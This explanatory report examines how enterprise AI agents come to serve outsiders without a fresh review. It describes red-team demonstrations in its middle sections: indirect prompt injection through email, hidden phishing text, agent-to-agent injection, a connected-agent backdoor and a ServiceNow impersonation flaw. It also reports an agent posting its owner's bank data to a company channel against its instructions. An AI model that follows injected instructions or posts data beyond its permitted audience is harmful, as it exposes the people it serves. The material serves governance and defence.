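# How deployed AI agents move from internal to external-facing roles without a new review

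## What an agent's role is and what a review approves

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps and operate other programs. A company might use one to answer staff questions about holiday policy or to draft replies to suppliers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

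Before anyone relies on an agent, a careful organisation checks it for a particular job, done for particular people. The job can later change without anyone rebuilding the agent, for example when a colleague gives a new group access to it, links it to another database, or starts sending its drafts without reading them. Whether the original check still covers the agent then depends on what the organisation approved.

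### What an agent consists of

Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists some common features of agents: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, distinguish agents from language models by the agents' ability to use tools. A language model alone produces text, whereas an agent can query a database or issue a refund.

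A company agent has five components that affect its use. The *model* is the language model that writes the text and picks the next step. Another company usually supplies it; Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they catalogued relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The *instructions* describe the job and its limits in plain language. *Connectors* let the agent read from or act in other systems, such as a customer database or a mailbox. *Channels* are the places where people can reach the agent, such as a staff chat, a website or an email address. The agent also works under an *account*, whose permissions determine which files it can open and which actions it can take.

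Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, requires no programming. The maker (the person who builds or configures the agent) describes it in plain language, attaches data and tools, and publishes it. Makers can use the same tool to build agents for staff and for customers. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* lists employee holiday benefits and shop opening hours together as sample subjects, and makers can publish agents to channels ranging from the workplace chat Teams to public websites and Facebook.

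The account an agent runs under is the component that people outside IT are most likely to overlook. An agent can work with the permissions of whoever is using it or with those of its maker. Microsoft warns in a security post that in the second case every user inherits the maker's access, so a new recruit could use the agent to read records that only the maker may open. In the post's invented example, someone on a support team writes simple instructions for a help desk agent, connects it to internal tables of customer information and turns off the login because they expect only colleagues to use it. According to the post, security teams rarely get a signal when an agent like this appears, and there is no review.

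### The five parts of a role

A reviewer can learn how an agent works from a list of its components, but much less about what could go wrong. Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share the same basic design. They say the legal requirements for an agent depend on the domain it works in, the actions it takes in other systems and the people whose rights those actions affect.

An agent's *role* is what an organisation uses it for, and it has five parts:

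- **Purpose:** the job the agent is there to do. (EU law has a narrower term, "intended purpose", for the use that a system's provider says it is meant for.)
- **Audience:** the people who can use it or who receive what it produces.
- **Inputs:** the content it takes in, and who wrote that content.
- **Data and tools:** what it can read, and what it can change.
- **Authority:** how far its output settles what happens.

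Inputs need a separate entry because they can come from outside even when all the users are internal. An agent that only three employees can use may still read every email that strangers send to the sales address. IMDA contrasts an agent that consults a knowledge base kept by trusted colleagues with one that reads the open web, where a page may contain a *prompt injection*, text written to make the model follow an outsider's commands.

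An agent's audience has five levels: its maker, a team, all staff, named partners (such as contractors or suppliers) and the public. At each step, the organisation knows less about the users and has less control over them. An internal agent becomes external when its audience widens from all staff to named partners.

Some risk scales do not clearly separate internal agents from external-facing ones. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and put an agent in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any of them. One dimension, "blast radius", measures how many people a failure could harm. Its top band includes both enterprise-wide and public-facing agents, so the score doesn't change when an agent that serves all staff starts serving the public. Their worked example also treats customer-facing question-and-answer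 agents and internal document chatbots as a single type, with a blast radius of 1 and medium risk overall. Under their rubric, a public-facing agent would score 3 and be high risk. They do tell users to score the actual system rather than rely on its type.

Authority also has five levels. An agent that helps with refund requests could sit at any of them.

| Authority | What the refund agent does | What an employee does |
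|---|---|---|
| Retrieves | Finds the order and the refund policy | Everything else |
| Drafts | Writes a reply to the customer | Decides, edits and sends |
| Recommends | Proposes a refund and an amount | Makes the decision |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment and makes it once approved | Approves or refuses |
| Acts alone | Pays the refund and tells the customer | Perhaps checks a sample later |

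This ladder resembles a better-known one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unattended is still highly autonomous.

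Their definition covers the extent to which developers *designed* an agent to work without its user. Authority, as used here, is the extent to which the agent's output determines decisions in practice. When staff stop checking that output, the agent's authority grows even though its design hasn't changed. US federal policy uses a similar test, attaching extra duties to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, as the National Law Review reports.

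Reviewers can easily misjudge even the level of autonomy an agent was designed to have. Staufer and colleagues found that on the 13 enterprise platforms in their index, the maker sets an agent's triggers and limits by hand, sometimes with modest AI help. But the finished agent often runs at the third to fifth of Feng's levels, starting work when an email arrives or a database changes. A reviewer who saw only how the agent was configured would therefore underestimate its autonomy.

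### What a review examines and who signs it

A *review* is the assessment and sign-off that an organisation requires before it uses an agent in a given role. IMDA's guidance gives a fair picture of what a review covers. The reviewer first considers how much damage an error could do: how well this line of work tolerates mistakes, what sensitive data the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone could undo its actions. The reviewer then considers how likely something is to go wrong, which depends on the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, its exposure to outside systems and the complexity of the task. The agent is then tested on whether it finishes the task correctly, asks for human approval when policy requires it, calls the right tools with the right permissions, and copes with errors.

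The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns such questions into a points system. It is a mandatory questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, including 52 for effects on people, 55 for data and 15 for the algorithm itself. If a department scores at least 80% on safeguards, its risk score is reduced by 15%. The final score places the project in one of four impact levels. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before production, to confirm that the answers match what they built.

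Whoever owns the work is usually responsible for signing off, and technical staff advise. In November 2024, the Government of Canada proposed text that makes the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official named by the department's head, responsible for completing the assessment. IMDA reports that at the accountancy firm PwC in Singapore, a "use case owner" confirms that a report-drafting agent suits its purpose, and the owner remains accountable for its use. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the employees who use the drafts approve each one.

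The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. The lowest-level agents go through a light procedure, the middle ones go through an AI impact assessment, and the highest go on to an architecture review, with testing where appropriate. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents in their top tier may need board approval. The PwC and MSD accounts are case studies of the companies' own procedures, so they are better evidence of how firms design reviews than of how well those reviews work. An agent that enters through MSD's light procedure and later gains authority will not have undergone the checks meant for its new level unless someone sends it back for review.

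### Why an approval covers only the role examined

Test results apply to the conditions tested. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel check whether its internal agent would leak information between departments. According to IMDA, Knovel used seven user accounts and four business domains. The testers logged in as users with restricted access and gradually moved towards forbidden subjects over several turns, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account cleared only for property. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. This is a sound way to test boundaries between those seven accounts, but the results would not cover an eighth account belonging to a contractor.

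Access that makes an agent useful inside a company can make it unsafe once outsiders can use it. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that also appears in IMDA's guidance, runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate work across teams. For its first agent facing outsiders, the company created a new one rather than opening up an internal agent. It gave the new agent a separate, curated set of data, added guardrails against disclosing secrets, and had employees vet each outside message before the agent received it.

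Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a "static snapshot" and ask users to repeat the scoring when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. The Government of Canada requires departments to update their assessments when a system's functionality or scope changes, but in both cases someone has to notice the change first.

A change in an agent's role is easier to notice when there is a written record of what the review covered. This record, the *approved envelope*, lists the limits on audience, inputs, data, tools and authority within which the approval holds. Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, has an agent that helps staff document where a client's wealth came from. Based on IMDA's account, its envelope would be roughly as follows. The audience is relationship managers and compliance staff. The inputs are clients' financial documents, such as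 tax submissions and company reports. The agent may extract, draft and check, using internal guidelines and benchmarks, and it runs only when a predefined workflow starts it. Its authority stops at drafting, and designated people validate and approve each memo.

Purpose is not part of the envelope because no setting records it. If the bank began using the memos to pick clients for a sales campaign, every limit above would still hold, but the agent would have a job that nobody had assessed. An organisation therefore needs to write down the purpose alongside the limits. If it records neither, people can argue indefinitely over whether a role has changed.

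### Role expansion and what it is confused with

*Role expansion* is a change that takes an agent beyond the role the organisation approved it for. It may affect any of the five parts and may come from a deliberate decision or from habit.

Role expansion differs from a decline in the model's accuracy, which IMDA calls model drift. With model drift, the agent does the same job less accurately, perhaps because the documents or the questions have changed. Role expansion can happen while accuracy on the old job is perfect, so a dashboard that tracks correct answers to staff questions would show nothing unusual on the day customers gained access.

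*Goal drift* concerns an agent's behaviour during a task. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as a tendency to deviate from a baseline when the agent meets competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. For example, an agent told to maximise a fund's profit has drifted if it begins to pursue something else. In role expansion, the organisation changes how it uses the agent, which may still do exactly what its users ask.

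A planned launch is harder to distinguish from a move made without a new review, because the two can look the same from outside. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began rolling out AI coding assistants in October 2025, at first only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The second phase, which according to IMDA was just beginning when the guidance came out in May 2026, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies and then to outside vendors and contractors. In the meantime, GovTech had started on central logging and a controlled route to approved tools, and had tested the safeguards with simulated attacks, so its assessment expanded along with the group of users. A launch plan alone would not have been enough, because without that work the later users would have fallen outside anything GovTech had examined.

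### Three cases

Opening a staff agent to contractors is role expansion if the envelope is limited to "employees". The audience moves from all staff to named partners, and the agent now takes in text from people outside the organisation. The way access is set up may widen the audience further than anyone intended. According to a Microsoft support article, users from another organisation's directory cannot open a Copilot Studio agent directly. The article suggests either configuring a login manually or requiring no login, then sharing a web link. Without a login, anyone who obtains the link can use the agent, so its audience is in effect the public. Contractors who already have staff accounts are a harder case. If the envelope covers "everyone in the company directory", it included them from the start, and the problem is how the reviewers worded it.

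When staff routinely send a drafting agent's text without reading it, the agent's role has expanded through authority. The organisation approved an agent that drafts, and it now has one that in effect writes to customers alone, although nobody has changed a setting and the design is the same as before on Feng's scale. The change is difficult to date because it takes a settled habit across a team, not one hurried employee on one afternoon. To help with this, IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or modify what the agent proposes and how long they take to review it. Review times are needed as well because a low rate of changes may only mean that the drafts are good, while a two-second review of a full page shows that nobody read it.

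**The agent's underlying model is replaced, but its role stays the same.** The purpose, audience, inputs, data, tools and authority are all as approved, so this is not role expansion. The approval is still less well supported, because the tests were run on the old model. Such swaps can be easy to make; nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. IMDA counts a model update as a material change that may call for a full governance review. The organisation should repeat its tests on the new model, but it can test against the old envelope. In the cases of the contractors and the unread drafts, it first has to decide whether it wants the new role at all.

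## How settings and connections open an internal agent to outsiders

Changing a company agent's settings or connections can let outsiders use it, expose it to material from outside the company, or let it send output to outside recipients. One person can often make such a change alone, from a settings panel or a consent screen, and usually for a sensible reason.

Most of the public evidence about these changes comes from security researchers, who set up an agent and show what an attacker could make it do. These demonstrations prove that a product allowed something on the day of the test, but not that anyone was harmed. Suppliers also give hypothetical examples in their guidance. A few people have described incidents that happened to them, including a company founder whose finance agent posted private bank balances in a work chat in October 2026.

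### Ten misconfigurations in Copilot Studio

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers listed ten misconfigurations they repeatedly see in agents. They wrote the list for security teams and included search queries for finding each problem in Copilot Studio. Most of the ten change who can use an agent or what it can reach, so they can also take an agent beyond what it was approved for.

An *HTTP request* is a direct call to a web address and can bypass the checks in a managed connector. *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for linking language models to tools and data.

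| Misconfiguration | What it changes | Part of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organisation or a broad group | People with no connection to the work can use the agent | Audience |
| No login | Anyone with the link can use it | Audience |
| Risky HTTP requests | It can contact other services outside the usual controls | Data and tools |
| Email to outside addresses, or to recipients the agent picks | Its output can leave the company | Audience and authority |
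| Unused agents, connections and actions | Old access stays open | None directly |
| Maker's credentials | Every user gets the maker's access | Data and tools |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | People who can view its design can copy them | None directly |
| MCP tools that nobody maintains | It keeps links to systems it may not need | Data and tools |
| No instructions | The model has no description of the job it should stick to | Purpose |
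| No active owner | Nobody is responsible for it | None directly |

Three of these problems make an earlier expansion of an agent's role harder to notice or undo, though they don't change the role themselves. A published agent that nobody uses will still respond if someone calls it. If its owner has left the company, probably nobody will ask whether the original approval still covers its role.

These problems can combine in a single agent. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, the maker of a help desk agent connects it to customer information and then makes it available without a login. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten risks it lists, but doesn't say which ones.

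Connecting the database and removing the login together gave anyone with the link a way to get customer information. Neither step looks alarming alone, because connecting the database didn't change who could use the agent and removing the login didn't change what it could read. A reviewer might reasonably approve a staff agent that reads customer records, or a public agent that gives out opening hours, but neither approval would cover a public agent that reads customer records.

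### How outside people gain access

According to Microsoft, people often share an agent with the whole organisation because it is quick. The new users may not know what the agent is for and may trigger a sensitive action by accident. An intruder who has taken over a junior employee's account can also use the agent.

Broad sharing usually keeps an agent inside the company, but it can extend to other organisations. Microsoft's query for this problem also checks for agents shared across several *tenants*, the separate accounts that Microsoft gives each customer organisation. Sharing can also let people do more than ask an agent questions. In August 2024, the security researcher Michael Bargury listed 15 problems with Copilot Studio, including giving guests too much ownership of an agent. A guest with editing rights could change what the agent does.

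**Removing the login** has a larger effect, because the platform then cannot identify the user. An anonymous visitor has no company account, so the agent must use someone else's access, such as the maker's, to fetch any restricted record. Microsoft says agents can end up without a login because makers turn it off for a test, think it is optional, or leave the setting as they found it.

The default for that setting has changed over time. Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect who is now chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, presented his findings at the Black Hat conference. According to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy*, he found that Copilot Studio's initial settings left many agents open to the public without a login. A maker could also build their own identity into an agent, so that a stranger using it would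 have the maker's access. Bargury's team searched the web for open Copilot Studio agents and found tens of thousands.

That number includes agents of every kind, and many companies use Copilot Studio to build public assistants on purpose, so it doesn't measure how many agents meant for staff had become public by mistake. Bargury also told Dark Reading that Microsoft had fixed the problems he reported and had given administrators new controls, including one that stops staff from creating publicly shared agents. The article doesn't cover whether the fixes changed existing agents.

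By February 2026, a Microsoft post described login as on by default. A maker who chooses "No authentication" sees warnings when designing and publishing the agent, and administrators can block the option across the organisation. Yet the same post lists leaving the setting "in its default state" as one cause of agents without a login. These statements conflict unless the second refers to older agents or other products, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it does.

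Even a reliable warning goes only to the person who has just decided to remove the login. The maker of the help desk agent could have read both warnings and continued in good faith, believing that only colleagues had the link. The warnings confirm that the maker intended the setting, but they don't involve the person who approved the agent for staff use.

In November 2026, a supplier and a group of researchers disagreed about a similar default for apps rather than agents. *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes the security company Claroc's tests of apps made with Grok Build, a tool from SpaceXSI, the company that combines SpaceX and xAI. Of the 37,571 apps still online, 94.7% opened without a login. Most were trivial, such as games and calculators, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data.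 One was an internal SpaceXSI sales tool with customer details.

SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, and that publishing takes several steps. Claroc answered that when it published from its own paid account, "anyone with the link" was already selected in the panel. Both statements could be true because, as henry points out, whether an app is private before publication is separate from who can open it afterwards. The apps' random web addresses were hard to guess, but Claroc could find them in databases that record which addresses people look up. A company that relies on an unlisted link to keep an agent internal has the same weakness.

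**Adding a channel** gives the agent's services to everyone who already uses that channel, such as all visitors to a public website or all members of a workplace chat. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes shared agents that can use applications such as Salesforce and GitHub. A colleague can invite one of these agents to a channel in the workplace chat service Slack, where everyone can question it and see its answers.

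Companies can also invite outside guests into Slack channels. If a product doesn't treat guests differently from staff, a supplier in the channel becomes part of the agent's audience as soon as the agent joins. An agent may also be in a staff-only channel for months before a project manager adds a contractor for unrelated reasons. The agent's audience then includes named partners as well as staff, although nobody has opened its settings and the project manager may not know it is there.

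### Access through another agent

An agent can also become reachable from outside when another agent calls it. In 2025, Microsoft announced Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that lets one agent use another's knowledge and tools. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* compares the feature to reusing code, which saves a team from having to fix the same error everywhere it has copied the logic.

Suppose a staff agent can look up orders, and an employee is building an assistant for the company's website in the same *environment*, the container in which Copilot Studio groups agents under shared policies. To avoid building the lookup twice, the employee connects the website assistant to the staff agent. When a visitor asks about an order, the assistant passes the request to the staff agent and the answer goes back to the visitor, but the staff agent's list of channels still shows only the staff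 chat.

*Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers at Zenity Labs created a malicious agent, connected it to a trusted one in the same environment, and used the trusted agent's tools. In one scenario, the tool sent email from the company's official domain, which an attacker could use for convincing fraud. The calls left no messages in the trusted agent's activity tab. Zenity also found that the feature that allows these connections was on by default for new agents, and that Copilot Studio had no built-in way to see which other agents had connected.

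The researchers advised companies to assume that any agent with the feature switched on is "accessible to the entire internet anonymously". This is a cautious rule for reviewers, but it overstates what the researchers demonstrated. The feature connects agents within one environment, so an outsider can use it only through an agent there that is already public or that they have gained control of. An employee with permission to build agents could create this opening deliberately, or by accident, as in the website example.

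Underhill's article includes no reply from Microsoft, and the company's February 2026 list, published about two months later, has no entry for Connected Agents. In the list, Microsoft says more generally that environments enforce data and security policies, and that administrators should plan them carefully to prevent oversharing. Zenity objects that the feature treats every agent inside an environment as equally trustworthy. Microsoft's advice would reduce the risk if a company kept public and internal agents in separate environments, but it doesn't address Zenity's complaints about the default setting or the missing activity messages, or make clear whether Microsoft considers the behaviour a flaw.

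Work on a different agent can make the staff agent's approval out of date, which is hard for a reviewer to catch. The colleague who builds the website assistant may well send it for review, but the reviewer will not consider the staff agent unless they check what the assistant connects to.

### How an older chat channel came to run newer agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, runs a fixed script that matches the user's request, for example to reset a password or file a ticket. Companies can connect Virtual Agent to outside chat services, so employees can get help from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Each script allows only the steps its developer wrote, which limited the damage a badly protected connection could do.

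ServiceNow later introduced AI agents, which plan their own steps and can change records, and built part of their access on the older Virtual Agent. *Now Assist AI agents capabilities*, ServiceNow documentation updated in February 2026, explains that one channel for starting these agents uses Virtual Agent's framework for custom chat connections. Agents that run in the background this way can work with either the newer or the older chat panel.

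Customers had reasons to want the two connected. In *Exposing AI Agents via Virtual Agent API*, a September 2025 post on ServiceNow's forum, timwu (2025) said the company's new AI agent worked well in the newer chat window and asked how to reach it through the programming interface of the older chatbot, Virtual Agent. Another member replied that the interface was strictly for Virtual Agent and that AI agents would run only through supported channels. The reply was not an official statement, but it matched what many people believed about the product.

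On 23 October 2025 the security company AppOmni reported to ServiceNow that the older interface could start AI agents that nobody had deployed to any channel. The only requirements were that the agent was active and the person making the request had the right permissions. AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello also found that newly added connections used the same secret at every customer and accepted an email address as proof of who was writing. An outsider could therefore pose as an administrator and use that person's permissions.

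In Costello's demonstration, an outsider used an example agent supplied by ServiceNow to create a new account with full administrative rights. The agent's settings required confirmation before each change, but the agent accepted that confirmation from the same conversation, so the impostor could approve their own request. An approval step protects a company only if the system has properly checked the approver's identity.

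ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems on 30 October, a week after the report, by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January. A researcher demonstrated the flaw on a real product, but CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited it before the fix. The article lists the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

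The identity flaw was an ordinary security bug, and ServiceNow fixed it. The finding about deployment matters more for role expansion. A reviewer could have recorded that an agent was "not deployed to any channel" and wrongly assumed that this limited who could use it. AppOmni recommends switching off unused agents for this reason. It sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its account of the dates and the fix matches CyberScoop's.

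### How outside content reaches an agent

An agent that only employees use starts receiving text from strangers once someone connects it to a mailbox, a support ticket queue or a form on the company's website.

Employees can often connect an agent to their mailbox without involving IT. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that, by default, Microsoft 365 employees can let an app read their email by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen. Administrators can restrict this to apps from verified publishers or prohibit it. If they leave the default in place, an agent that previously read only internal documents can start reading messages from anyone who knows the employee's address.

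A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone who never uses the agent can therefore attack it by putting instructions in something it will read, such as an email. This is called *indirect prompt injection*.

The harm an attacker can do through a connected mailbox depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent only writes summaries, the worst result may be a misleading summary. An agent that can also search a customer database and send email might send customer records to a stranger. An organisation therefore cannot judge the risk of a new connector without considering the agent's other capabilities.

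Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated the more serious outcome in 2025. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), they built a copy of a flagship Copilot Studio agent made by the consultancy McKinsey. An email to the copy caused it to reply with customer data. The researchers didn't attack McKinsey's own agent. The website's author, who is usually suspicious of security companies' reports because they often exaggerate, called this one "sobering reading".

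In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the researchers write that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical and issued a fix within two months, after which their messages no longer worked. Microsoft didn't give them details of the fix, but they concluded from their own tests that it was mainly a filter for injected instructions. If they are right, the fix lowers the risk without removing it, because the filter could miss a new wording.

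Microsoft's later guidance also relies on several layers of protection. Copilot Studio scans incoming text for common injection attempts, and Microsoft Defender security software can inspect an agent's actions as it works and block harmful ones. Microsoft still advises makers to require human approval for risky actions and to write clear instructions, because an agent without them is easier to divert.

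Injected text can also spread from one agent to another. CyberScoop describes how AppOmni's researchers tested agent discovery, a ServiceNow feature that lets agents find and help each other. In the tests, users with few permissions placed instructions in data fields. When an agent working for a more senior user processed the fields, it recruited more powerful agents to carry out the instructions. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. By default, the product put agents into teams and made them discoverable.

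ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour but said it was intentional, and updated its documentation to explain the options. The researchers and ServiceNow disagree over whether ServiceNow should have chosen a safer default or the customer should have changed the setting. The tests used accounts inside the organisation, but a company that lets customers fill in support tickets may put outsiders' text into similar fields.

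Attackers have also started writing text for AI assistants. Heaton cites an account by the security company Malwarebytes, based on research by another company, Barracuda, of phishing emails containing text that people cannot see but software can read. In one example, the attacker used hidden text to instruct an assistant to add a fake urgent task, changing a supplier's bank details, to its summary. Heaton doesn't report that any company made a payment as a result. This kind of attack could work even if the assistant couldn't take actions itself, as long as the person reading the summary trusted it.

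### How output leaves the organisation

An internal agent that only employees can use can still contact outsiders. Microsoft warns that makers often add an email action for a test or a routine notification without specifying the recipient. The agent then chooses the address and writes the message each time it runs. A maker might do this so the agent can send reports to whichever colleague asks for one, but the same setting lets it email anyone.

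According to Microsoft, an open recipient field is most dangerous when an attacker can influence what the agent reads, because the attacker can then instruct the agent to email data out. A maker can also have an agent email outside addresses for a legitimate reason, such as sending updates to suppliers. Microsoft points out that sensitive information may still leave this way if nobody checks the messages. In both cases, the agent's authority has changed along with its audience, because a report that an employee used to read and forward now goes straight to the recipient.

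Information can end up in the wrong place without an attacker. In early October 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, wrote on X that an AI agent, a Grok Bot made by SpaceXSI, had posted his personal bank balances in the company's Slack. The message appeared under Mac's name and listed expenses in detail, including work on a home gym. When Mac complained, the agent apologised and offered to delete the message. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, quotes Mac's posts and describes screenshots of the exchange.

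According to Heaton, who draws on a report by Business Insider, Mac had set up the agent as a personal finance chief to produce a monthly report. It had read-only access to Mac's personal accounts and was told to report only to Mac, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted the report in a company channel named "Exec-team". Mac's head of product assumed Mac had meant to share the company's balance and sent a message about it.

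The similar names probably explain why the agent picked that channel, but it also needed access to the company's Slack. Mac had connected Slack to only one of several personal agents, but according to Heaton they all shared the same connections, so a different agent could post the bank details there. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer, which is compatible with Heaton's explanation.

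This was a real incident, and the evidence is mainly the owner's own account. It involved a personal agent that no company had reviewed, and private information entered a workplace rather than leaving it. But a company might rely on the same safeguards. Read-only access prevented the agent from moving money but did not limit where it could post what it read. The agent was told to report only to Mac, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction.

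Mac responded by disconnecting the agents from Google, calendars, banking and payments. Heaton argues that businesses should worry more about the reverse, where an agent connected to a work mailbox carries company information into a private chat. Heaton's consultancy, Steelwise, has also written about how AI coding agents at more than 300 organisations published over 13,000 internal screenshots, again without an attack.

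## How an assistant's drafts and answers become decisions

Staff who stop reading an assistant's drafts give it more authority, even if nobody changes a setting. It also gains authority when a draft becomes part of an official record or when someone bases a decision on its summary.

Suppose a housing office approves an assistant to summarise applicants' files and draft letters, on the understanding that caseworkers make the decisions. The assistant also writes notes of phone calls. A caseworker pastes one into a file, and six months later a colleague treats it as a record of what the applicant said, unaware that software wrote it. A manager choosing between two families reads only the assistant's summaries because each file is eighty pages long.

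None of these people has bypassed a technical limit, and the assistant's logs would look much as they did in its first week, so direct evidence of such habits is scarce. The best figures on declining approval come from a coding tool. Official inquiries into a US health service and an English police force show how drafts and answers can gain authority.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how people loosen their control over Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, as they get used to it. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking.

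People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The increase was gradual, which Anthropic interprets as a steady build-up of trust.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, reports from the same study that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures. The interruption rate was nearly twice as high among experienced users, but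 they still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. The rate also doesn't show whether users who didn't interrupt were watching.

Less checking can be reasonable if the work has improved. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also studied agents its customers had built, using a sample of almost a million individual tool calls (single actions, such as a database query). People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

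These results apply only partly to office work. They come from one supplier, in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude Code's users overwhelmingly write software, which they can run to see whether it works. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. But people may also skip checks they find difficult, and data from programmers can't show which effect is stronger. Every user starts with manual approval, so some of the increase may come from people switching to the settings they wanted from the start. Users who reach 750 sessions also presumably like the tool, and more cautious users may have left earlier.

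A bigger limit for an organisation trying to spot role expansion is that the study measures auto-approval, a deliberate choice that the software can log. A caseworker who clicks "send" without reading the draft leaves the same log entry as one who has read every word. The study could therefore miss much of the decline in checking that matters in an office. Review times, which IMDA suggests measuring, would be a better guide.

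Watching an agent and interrupting it is also a weaker safeguard once the agent writes to outsiders. A programmer can stop a coding agent halfway and undo its changes, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has read. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. The company argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That argument is much stronger for code edits than for messages to the public.

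### When advice becomes a decision

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the US federal test for whether AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The test applies to government agencies, and other laws use different tests.

Under the test, AI is *high-impact* when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

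- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The definition says "a principal basis," so a decision can have several, and an agency can't avoid the definition by pointing to something else the official considered. OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. It also lists purposes, including diagnosing patients and screening job applicants, that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency that thinks its use is an exception has to explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

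OMB's list of definitions doesn't include "principal basis". Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the head of the government's personnel office, partly explains the term. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal" and says an agency should identify what actually justifies the decision. The AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently examines the underlying documents and would reach the same result from them, but it is one if officials in practice ratify what the AI produces, even when the procedure includes a review step. Kupor wrote the guidance to encourage agencies to use more AI in hiring, and OMB's memorandum takes precedence if the two conflict.

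Suppose 200 people apply for a federal job, and an AI tool compares each application with the minimum qualifications and proposes rejecting 160. The hiring official reads the other 40 applications in full. For the 160, the official reads the tool's reasons instead of the full applications, finds them sensible and signs the rejections.

The official signed all 200 decisions, but the tool's output is a principal basis for 160 of them. By Kupor's standard, an official who restates the AI's reasons without checking the application has let the AI justify the decision. The agency would have to treat this use as high-impact even if its written procedure requires a person to review every rejection.

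The case is borderline if a more careful official opens each rejected application and checks the passage that the tool cites. If the tool reports that an applicant has two years' experience instead of the required three, the official finds the entry and confirms it. This check catches false statements, but it misses omissions, such as another job that the applicant described in an attachment the tool overlooked.

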